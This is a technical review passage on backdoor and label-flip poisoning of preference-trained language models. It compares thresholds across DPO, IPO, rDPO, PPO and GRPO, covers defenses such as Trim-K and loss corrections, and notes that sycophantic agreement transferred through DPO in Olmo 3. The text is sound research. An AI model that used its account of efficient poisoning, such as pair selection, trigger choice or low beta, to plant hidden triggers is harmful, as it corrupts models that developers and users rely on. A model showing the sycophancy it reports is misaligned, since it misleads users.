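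Theory gives a more general reason to expect an advantage from selection. In a log-linear policy, the implicit-reward gap between two answers is linear in the parameters, so flipping comparison $i$ changes the gradient by the same vector, $\beta x_i$, throughout training, where $x_i$ is the difference between the answers' features.

Yang and colleagues use this property to turn an attack into a problem of addition. At the attacker's target policy, the honest comparisons still pull the parameters away with some total gradient $g^\dagger$. The attacker needs a set of flips whose fixed changes cancel it. Since features have a length of at most 1, one flip contributes at most $2\beta$, and exact success requires at least

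$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. The attacker may need many more, or find the target out of reach, because only the pairs already in the dataset are available. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is computationally hard in general.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found in their experiments that a lower β makes the model more vulnerable, although the bound seems to imply that it protects the model by weakening each flip. A lower β also weakens the honest comparisons' pull by the same factor, so apart from any ridge penalty this factor cancels, leaving the weight of the honest comparisons at the target. If the target contradicts them, that weight is smaller at a low β, because the same change in the policy produces a smaller implicit-reward gap.

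Kusaka and colleagues arrive at a lower bound from the reward model's side. Let $\delta$ list how much an attack changes the probability of each label. With $n$ features, only the part of $\delta$ that lies in a certain subspace of at most $n$ dimensions affects the learned reward. If $P\delta$ is that part, the cheapest attack with the same effect costs at least

$$\frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\max_i|(P\delta)_i|}$$

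flips. The researchers' experiments confirm that removing the wasted changes saves the most flips when features are few relative to comparisons. Careless flips therefore waste effort against a reward model too, at least one with fixed features.

### When every label agrees

The best argument for a difference between the routes comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose a share $p$ of labels prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The best policy under the Bradley-Terry model then satisfies

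$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the last factor grows without limit for any β. If the labels are unanimous, the best policy never gives the losing answer, and the KL penalty has no effect.

Small samples make unanimity common. Even if 80% of annotators would prefer $y$, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. When a dataset records only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Similar pairs with different labels partly offset this effect.

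Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a reward model limits the problem because it underfits. Fitting unanimous pairs exactly would push their scores infinitely far apart, but regularization and limited training keep the gap finite, so the KL penalty still works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

Poisoned comparisons with a rare trigger are such a case. An underfitted reward model might rank every triggered pair wrongly but by small margins, and a KL penalty could keep those margins from changing the policy much. This would explain why Rando and Tramèr's policies showed no backdoor at 4% poisoning, even though the reward model had learned most of the reversal. It is the most convincing mechanism proposed for how a reward model could filter out poisoning.

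How far the DPO loss itself is to blame remains largely untested. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues studied only toy problems with a handful of possible answers, and they compared DPO with their own alternative, not with a reward-model pipeline. After 18,000 training steps on three comparisons, DPO gave the winning answer almost all the probability at every β they tried. A language model trained for one or two epochs stops far short of that, and they acknowledge that early stopping also restrains DPO.

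Which method underfits more is therefore a practical question. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained both on random labels, DPO memorized them and the explicit reward model did not, which supports the argument. But under plain gradient descent with equal learning rates, DPO should fit labels more slowly, because its updates to the implicit reward shrink with β². Underfitting also weakens what the model learns from honest preferences, so it suppresses poison selectively only if the model learns the trigger later than the rest. Researchers could test this by measuring the reward gap on triggered pairs, divided by β, for both methods throughout training.

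### A loss with a fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective when labels agree. Let $h$ be the implicit-reward gap divided by β. The IPO loss for a comparison is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO trains the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model, toward a fixed target and reduces it if it overshoots. In the IPO paper's example, where two answers start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, the best IPO policy gives the winner 62% of the probability when β is 1, while DPO gives it 100%.

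For a triggered group in which every label is false, IPO's target multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With a β of 0.1, the factor is 148, enough to raise an answer's probability from 0.1% to 13%. With a β of 0.5, the factor is only 2.7. IPO still learns the false preference, but the developer can limit the damage by raising β.

An attacker can still plan label flips against IPO. The IPO losses for the two possible labels differ by $2h/\beta$, so a flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount in a log-linear policy, as it does with DPO.

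### Five losses on the same poisoned data

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, tested five direct methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO, SLiC-HF and rDPO) on Llama-2-7b, using HH-RLHF comparisons. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. SLiC-HF stops widening the gap between two answers once that gap passes a set margin, and also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. rDPO corrects for random label errors.

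The attack was meant to make answers less helpful, or less harmless, when a trigger appeared. An independent reward model scored the answers. The table shows, in points on a 100-point scale, how far those scores fell below a clean model's with the trigger and how far they differed in either direction without it.

| Method | Helpfulness, trigger | Helpfulness, no trigger | Harmlessness, trigger | Harmlessness, no trigger |
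|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 0.3 |

IPO had the smallest average drop under the trigger, 22.7 points compared with 30.0 for DPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because IPO resists overfitting. The other three methods had average drops between 27.6 and 28.6 points, so changing the loss helped them little. SimPO did about as well as the methods that keep the trained model close to a reference model, though it doesn't use one.

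IPO's advantage is also less clear than the averages suggest, because its helpfulness changed by 21.4 points even without the trigger. If that change was a decline, the attack spread to ordinary prompts rather than failing. The methods use β in different ways, or not at all, so some of the differences in their results may come from their settings.

The choice of base model mattered far more. In another test, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons so that a trigger would make models mention a chosen brand, politician or topic. With DPO and the same training settings for every model, average success ranged from 0.7% on Yi-1.5-9b to 82% on Qwen-1.5-14b.

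DPO was also harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Moving this attack from the comparisons to the SFT data raised its average success from 3.6% to 86.4% on Phi-2 and from 42.5% to 95.3% on Llama-3-8b. So a direct loss that only raises the probability of the planted answer can be much more vulnerable than one that compares two answers.

### Longer training and lower β

Training for more epochs usually strengthens an attack on DPO, but not on every model. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 4% of the comparisons used to train Llama 2, the poison score rose until the fourth epoch and then leveled off at about 3. Fu and colleagues trained the resistant Yi-1.5-9b for up to five epochs, and it still mentioned the planted names in fewer than 10% of answers, with no steady rise from epoch to epoch.

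A lower β probably helps the attacker because false labels keep affecting training for longer. A comparison's weight falls only as the implicit-reward gap widens, and that gap is β times the change in the log of the two answers' probability ratio. To reach a gap of 2, this log ratio has to change by 4 if β is 0.5, but by 20 if β is 0.1. A lower β also shrinks the gradient, but RMSprop, the optimizer Pathmanathan and colleagues used, largely cancels such constant factors.

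### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed rDPO for labels that flip at random with a known probability ε below one half. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss for the opposite label, rDPO minimizes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For log-linear policies with good data coverage, rDPO provably approaches the best policy as data accumulate. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many when ε is 0.4.

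rDPO's correction is badly suited to a backdoor. It adds $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ to the weight of every comparison, including those with false labels, and this addition stays constant throughout training. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and they rely on the correctly labeled majority to outweigh it, but the comparisons that contain the trigger have no such majority. In PoisonBench, rDPO did only slightly better than DPO on average.

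An older method, label smoothing, subtracts ε from the weight instead. Training then stops widening a gap at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, even when all the labels agree. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 2.2, but if β is also 0.1, a gap that size still multiplies an answer's odds by about 3.5 billion. Smoothing would restrain a backdoor only if the developer also used a higher β.

### Defending against deliberate flips

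In their October 2026 paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues base a defense on the fixed gradient change that makes attacks easy to plan. The size of this change, $\beta\|x_i\|$, is the same whichever answer the label favors, so a developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. The defense uses this size to choose which $K$ comparisons to remove (Trim-K) or down-weight (Soft-Trim-K).

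The guarantee for Trim-K does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. In ordinary DPO, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The Trim-K bound that depends only on the scores contains the same quantity plus two more terms. Trimming helps if removing honest pairs changes the average gradient by much less than this worst case, and whether it does depends on the dataset. The guarantee for the final parameters also divides by a curvature constant proportional to β², which can be very small.

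In tests on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated flips on high-impact pairs. The analysis assumes log-linear policies, and the only other policies tested were small nonlinear ones. Trimming would do little against a random triggered attack. If an attacker flips 212 of 42,537 comparisons at random and the developer trims the 212 with the highest scores, trimming would remove only about one poisoned comparison by chance.

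### The same corrections in reward models

Chowdhury and colleagues applied both smoothing and their own correction to reward-model training, then ran PPO. They used 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, to train GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews. The table shows the average sentiment score, which has a practical maximum of 1.

| | Clean labels | Flipped, usual loss | Flipped, smoothed loss | Flipped, corrected loss |
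|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction helped both PPO and DPO. With the usual loss functions, PPO's score fell more than DPO's, so the reward model offered no visible protection from random flips in this test. That ranking depends on when training stops, though, since DPO scored only 0.72 after 400 of its 1,000 steps. IPO scored 0.82 on the same flipped data, below DPO, so its smaller declines in PoisonBench do not carry over to random noise.

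Trimming should also transfer to reward models. Flipping a label changes the gradient by $x_i$ in a reward model with linear rewards and by $\beta x_i$ in DPO. The constant β does not affect the ranking of comparisons, so if both models use the same features, Trim-K would remove the same comparisons and leave the same false labels in both cases.

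## Why published poisoning rates differ

Most of the tenfold gap between the two best-known figures, 0.5% for DPO and 5% for PPO, comes from how the researchers chose which comparisons to poison. The training method probably matters too, but existing experiments do not show by how much. Dataset size does not explain the gap, because both figures are shares of the same 42,537 harmless-base comparisons, but it does make many other published rates hard to compare.

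### The main studies side by side

The table lists the attacks behind most of the published rates. Numbers in parentheses are counts of comparisons or, in the last row, of rated answers.

| Study | Training and model | Dataset | Poison | SFT data | Epochs; β | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Harmless-base (42,537) | Trigger, random flips | Poisoned | – | Accuracy on triggered pairs | Below 50% at 0.5% (212) |
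| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Harmless-base | Trigger, random flips | Poisoned | 1; tuned | Score from a clean reward model | Backdoor at 5% (2,130); at 3% (1,280) after 2 epochs |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, three 7B models | Harmless-base | Trigger, random flips | Not stated | 2–5; 0.1 | Score from a clean reward model, GPT-4 rating | Backdoor at about 4% (1,700) |
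| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, three 7B models | Harmless-base | Trigger, selected flips | Not stated | 2–5; 0.1 | Score from a clean reward model, GPT-4 rating | Backdoor at 0.5% (212) after 5 epochs |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | Harmless-base | Trigger, random flips | Clean | 1; 0.1 | Compliance with harmful requests | 92.8% at 1.5% (640) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model and PPO, Llama-3 and Qwen3 | Harmless-base | Trigger, random flips | Clean | 1; 0.3 | Compliance with harmful requests | Near 0% at 5% (2,130) |
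| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model and PPO, Llama-3 and Qwen3 | Harmless-base | Trigger, random flips | Poisoned | 1; 0.3 | Compliance with harmful requests | High at 5%, except on Qwen3 1.7B |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model and best-of-32, FLAN-T5 | SHP (349,000), helpful-base (44,000) | No trigger, newly written pairs | Poisoned | 3 rounds; no β | Answers with the planted opinion | 18 of 24 attacks worked at 1% (3,500) or 4.6% (2,000) |
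| Wang and colleagues | Reward model and PPO, LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF (330,000) | No trigger, selected flips | Clean | – | Average answer length | 36% longer at 5% (16,500) |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO, 22 models | HH-RLHF | Trigger, newly written answers | Clean | – | Answers naming a planted entity | 0.7% to 82% at 3% |
| Hillel and colleagues | DPO, Zephyr-7B | 2,000 examples | No trigger, false votes on the model's own answers | Clean | – | Choice of a false statement | 11% at 10% (200) |

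No two rows in the table differ only in the training method. Pathmanathan and colleagues came closest with a matched test, but they poisoned 10% of the comparisons, which is too many to locate a threshold.

### Shares and counts

A higher poisoning rate can mean fewer poisoned examples when the dataset is smaller. The 10% rate in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues was 200 examples, while the 1% that Baumgärtner and colleagues added to SHP was 3,500 pairs. Those 3,500 pairs are also more than 16 times the 212 comparisons in 0.5% of harmless-base.

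Hillel and colleagues varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately when they planted false financial news with KTO. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000, the model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. The success rate barely changed even though the poisoned share fell from 10% to about 1%. They suggest this is because every poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to cancel the push.

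The poisoned share of the data should matter more when the clean data directly contradict the attack. *TPO* (2026) tests a variant of DPO meant to withstand unreliable data. Its simulated attacker flips labels without a trigger, at rates of 10% to 40%, far above those for backdoors. The experiment also uses a different measure, testing only how accurately the model ranks pairs.

For attacks with a rare trigger, a correct poisoning percentage can still be misleading. Under PPO, it is still unclear whether the share of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number, because Rando and Tramèr's evidence that it does comes from a single run.

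### How the measure moves the threshold

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the poisoning threshold was 0.5% for the reward model and 5% for the policy. If they had tested only the reward model, the published headline figure for reward-model RLHF would be 0.5%, the same as for DPO.

Even for a single trained model, the threshold depends on how much of the unwanted behavior counts as success. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency of the planted name. For one company's name and Llama-3-8b, the fitted frequency is

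$$f = e^{143.37\,r - 7.41},$$

where $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. By this formula, the name appears in 1% of answers at a poisoning rate of 2.0%, in 10% at 3.6%, and in half of them at 4.7%. A researcher could therefore report a threshold of 2% or nearly 5% for the same attack on the same model.

This curve predicts that the share of answers containing the name rises from 0.06% without poison to 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Growth of this kind is slow at first and becomes steep only at higher rates. The curve therefore suggests the opposite of what Fu and colleagues conclude from such curves, which is that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behavior substantially.

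The way researchers generate test answers can also hide a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A policy that complies with 30% of triggered requests under ordinary sampling might refuse all of them under greedy decoding. Their 5% threshold may be the poisoning rate at which compliance became the most likely answer, and sampling might have revealed a weaker backdoor at a lower rate.

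Scores and compliance counts can also give different results. Sanderson and colleagues counted as a success any answer that agreed to a harmful request, even one that only offered to help and gave no harmful detail. A clean reward model tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail, so its scores can differ between two models with the same success rate.

The two measures that Pathmanathan and colleagues used also sometimes give different results. After two epochs, GPT-4 gave nearly the same rating to Llama 2 with 4% random poisoning (2.45) and with 1% selected poisoning (2.50), but the poison score was 0.41 with the random pairs and 1.32 with the selected ones.

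The poisoning rate an attack needs differs most between ranking answers and writing them. The 10% rate in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* was more than enough by the ranking measure but too low for a reliable attack by the attack success rate.

### The attacker's choices

Selecting which pairs to poison is the best-isolated cause of the low poisoning rate reported for DPO. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, selection reduced the number of poisoned pairs needed by a factor of roughly four or eight, depending on the measure.

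Selecting which pairs to poison does not always help so much. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked DPO in models that take images as well as text. They changed training images imperceptibly and left every label correct, with aims such as making the model call red cars blue. In three tasks with 2% or 5% poisoning, choosing the most influential pairs instead of random ones raised attack success from 74.2% to 79.8%, from 59.5% to 66.5%, and from 91.8% to 98.0%.

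These gains are small partly because random choice already worked well at those rates. Jian and Yang also tailored every candidate image to the same narrow aim, so even randomly chosen images helped the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues, by contrast, chose from ordinary comparisons and wanted the model to comply with harmful requests on any subject.

The wording of the trigger can matter more than selection. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the comparisons and tried eight triggers for planting the same company's name. Success rates ranged from 5% to 97% on Llama-3-8b and from 2% to more than 99% on Qwen-1.5-14b. Triggers that looked out of place in the conversation generally worked best. A common phrase is harder for a developer to notice, but the attacker may have to poison more comparisons to make it work.

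This difference does not explain why Sanderson and colleagues found DPO so easy to poison. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence, which should, if anything, have made the attack harder.

### Training settings and chance

Longer training strengthened the attacks under both PPO and DPO, and poisoned SFT data helped the attacker much more under PPO than under DPO. The effect of β is harder to estimate because Sanderson and colleagues, who tested both methods, did not vary it for either.

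Even when every setting is the same, chance can change the result considerably. Hu and colleagues trained their 4B model with three random seeds after poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a test with a rare trigger placed anywhere in the prompt, the share of individual answers containing the attacker's command ranged from 3.2% to 26.6% after DPO. The effects of pretraining poison may vary more than those of poisoned comparisons, but this range is still a reason not to read much into the difference between thresholds of 4% and 5%.

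Two sets of DPO experiments give the clearest sign of how much such details matter. Both Pathmanathan and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues flipped random harmless-base comparisons, added a trigger and set β to 0.1. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimated that the attack needs a poisoning rate of 4% to 5%, while Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% success at 1.5% after a single epoch.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the model's weights, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA. The two groups also used different base models and SFT data. Part of the gap may be an artifact of the rates tested, since Pathmanathan and colleagues tried nothing between 1% and 4%. Both groups used DPO, so the training route cannot explain the gap.

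### How much the training method explains

Two causes of the differences, sampling and the separate reward model, are part of the training method. The others are experimental choices that researchers could change without changing the method: the selection of pairs, the trigger, the SFT data, β, the number of epochs and the measure of success.

Differences between the experiments are enough to explain the tenfold gap between the headline rates of 0.5% and 5%. Selection alone accounts for a factor of four to eight, which leaves a factor of 1.25 to 2.5 for the switch from DPO to PPO, the extra epochs, the different models and chance. The two groups' DPO results with random flips differ by a similar factor, so the headline rates alone are not evidence that the training method matters.

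Two other comparisons point more clearly to the training method. On the same poisoned data, the threshold for Rando and Tramèr's policy was ten times that for their reward model. Some of this difference comes from the measure, because the reward model only had to rank answers wrongly, while the policy had to produce a harmful one. But at 4% poisoning the reward model had learned most of the reversal and the policy still refused, so the policy's training must have contributed.

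The other comparison is between DPO and PPO in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with clean SFT data. Poisoning succeeded against DPO at rates of 1.5% to 2% but failed against PPO at 5%, so the rate needed for PPO is at least 2.5 times as high, with no known upper limit. The lower β in the DPO runs could account for much of this difference, but the available data cannot separate its effect from that of sampling.

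The causes also can't be assigned fixed percentages of the gap, because how much a difference in experimental setup contributes can depend on the training method, as it does for poisoned SFT data.

### What developers train on in 2026

Most of these experiments simulate a dishonest human annotator. In the best-documented recent training pipelines, other AI models do much of the annotator's work.

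Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the change. For the second generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. For the third, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a breakdown of about 260,000 comparisons:

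| Comparisons | Number | How developers obtain the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | They prefer an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version |
| AI judge | 125,000 | A GPT model compares the answers |
| Conversations with several turns | 10,000 | Half use synthetic context and half use "self talk" |

The developers use these comparisons for DPO, after SFT. They then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The rule might check whether a mathematical answer is correct. For OLMo 2, they used RLVR on school mathematics, competition problems and instructions with checkable constraints.

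Olmo 3 uses preference comparisons in DPO but not in the reinforcement learning that follows, so poisoning thresholds measured with PPO have little relevance to it. Thresholds measured with DPO are more relevant, but they need converting because Olmo 3's preference dataset is larger. The 212 poisoned comparisons in the 0.5% attack would make up 0.08% of the Olmo 3 data, and the 2,130 in the 5% attack would make up 0.8%. If the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share of the data, these lower percentages are the better guide to what an attacker would need.

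Replacing annotators also changes who could carry out the attack. In delta learning, no annotator chooses between the answers, so an attacker would have to edit the finished dataset or interfere with a model that helps create it. A backdoor or bias in the larger Qwen3 model could affect the preferred answers in 125,000 comparisons, nearly half the dataset. None of the experiments in the table tested an attack of this kind.

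Unwanted behavior can spread through preference data without an attacker. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that sycophantic agreement in the 7B Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO and persisted through RLVR. Training on the AI-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. The comparisons can be about neutral subjects, so a developer who searched them for flattery might find nothing to remove.

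*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes how they deliberately made the rejected answers worse because DPO learned more from pairs with a strong contrast. If someone flipped labels in the finished dataset, that contrast would probably help the attack too.

The developers also limited differences in length, because the unfiltered comparisons favored longer answers. The limit lowered benchmark results after DPO but improved the model after reinforcement learning. It might catch an attack like Wang and colleagues', which rewarded length, but it would not detect a trigger.

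Olmo's data is unusually open, and companies with stronger models may work differently. OpenAI was still using human feedback in 2025, in the form of ChatGPT users' votes. The older experiments remain relevant to models trained on such feedback.

### When GRPO avoids poisoned comparisons

Sanderson and colleagues excluded GRPO from their experiments because, according to their appendix, it "forgoes a learned reward model entirely" and scores answers by rule. They conclude that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning, which is true of GRPO with a rule-based reward but not of GRPO in general.

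They cite *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, but its version of the algorithm uses a reward model to score 64 sampled answers to each question. GRPO omits PPO's value model, a separate network that predicts how much reward to expect, and uses the average score of the sampled answers instead.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise allows either a standard reward model or a verifiable reward. The algorithm and the source of the reward are therefore separate choices. GRPO, like PPO, can pass on the influence of poisoned comparisons in the reward model's training data. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model scored mathematical solutions, and the paper does not say that people supplied the comparisons.

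Some features of GRPO might make a poisoned reward model more dangerous. For example, sampling 64 answers to each prompt gives a rare planted behavior many more chances to earn a reward.

GRPO also rescales the scores within each group by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers shows the planted behavior, each of these scores $\Delta$ higher than the rest, and the rest all have the same score. The rescaled score of a planted answer is then

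$$\frac{\Delta-p\Delta}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

GRPO rescales rewards across the answers to a single prompt. If the honest answers all have the same score, the gap $\Delta$ between their score and a planted answer's cancels, so one planted answer among 64 gets a rescaled score of about 7.9 whether the reward model favors it by a little or a lot. Honest answers rarely have identical scores, so their ordinary variation would hide a very small gap. But a reward model that had only partly learned the trigger might do more damage under GRPO than under PPO, where small gaps may have little effect. Many PPO implementations also rescale, but usually across a batch of different prompts.

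Rule-based rewards suit only tasks whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO for writing, role-playing and question answering as well as for coding and mathematics. A program cannot easily judge whether a story is good, so training on such tasks generally needs a learned reward model or an AI judge.

When a rule supplies the reward, false comparisons cannot corrupt it, but the model may already have learned from them in an earlier DPO stage, and a later GRPO stage may not remove the damage. In Hu and colleagues' test with the rare trigger, average attack success on the 4B model was 16.4% after DPO and 12.5% after GRPO, a small drop given how much the three runs differed. An attacker can also target the rule-based stage directly, as Guo and colleagues did by poisoning the training prompts to plant a backdoor.
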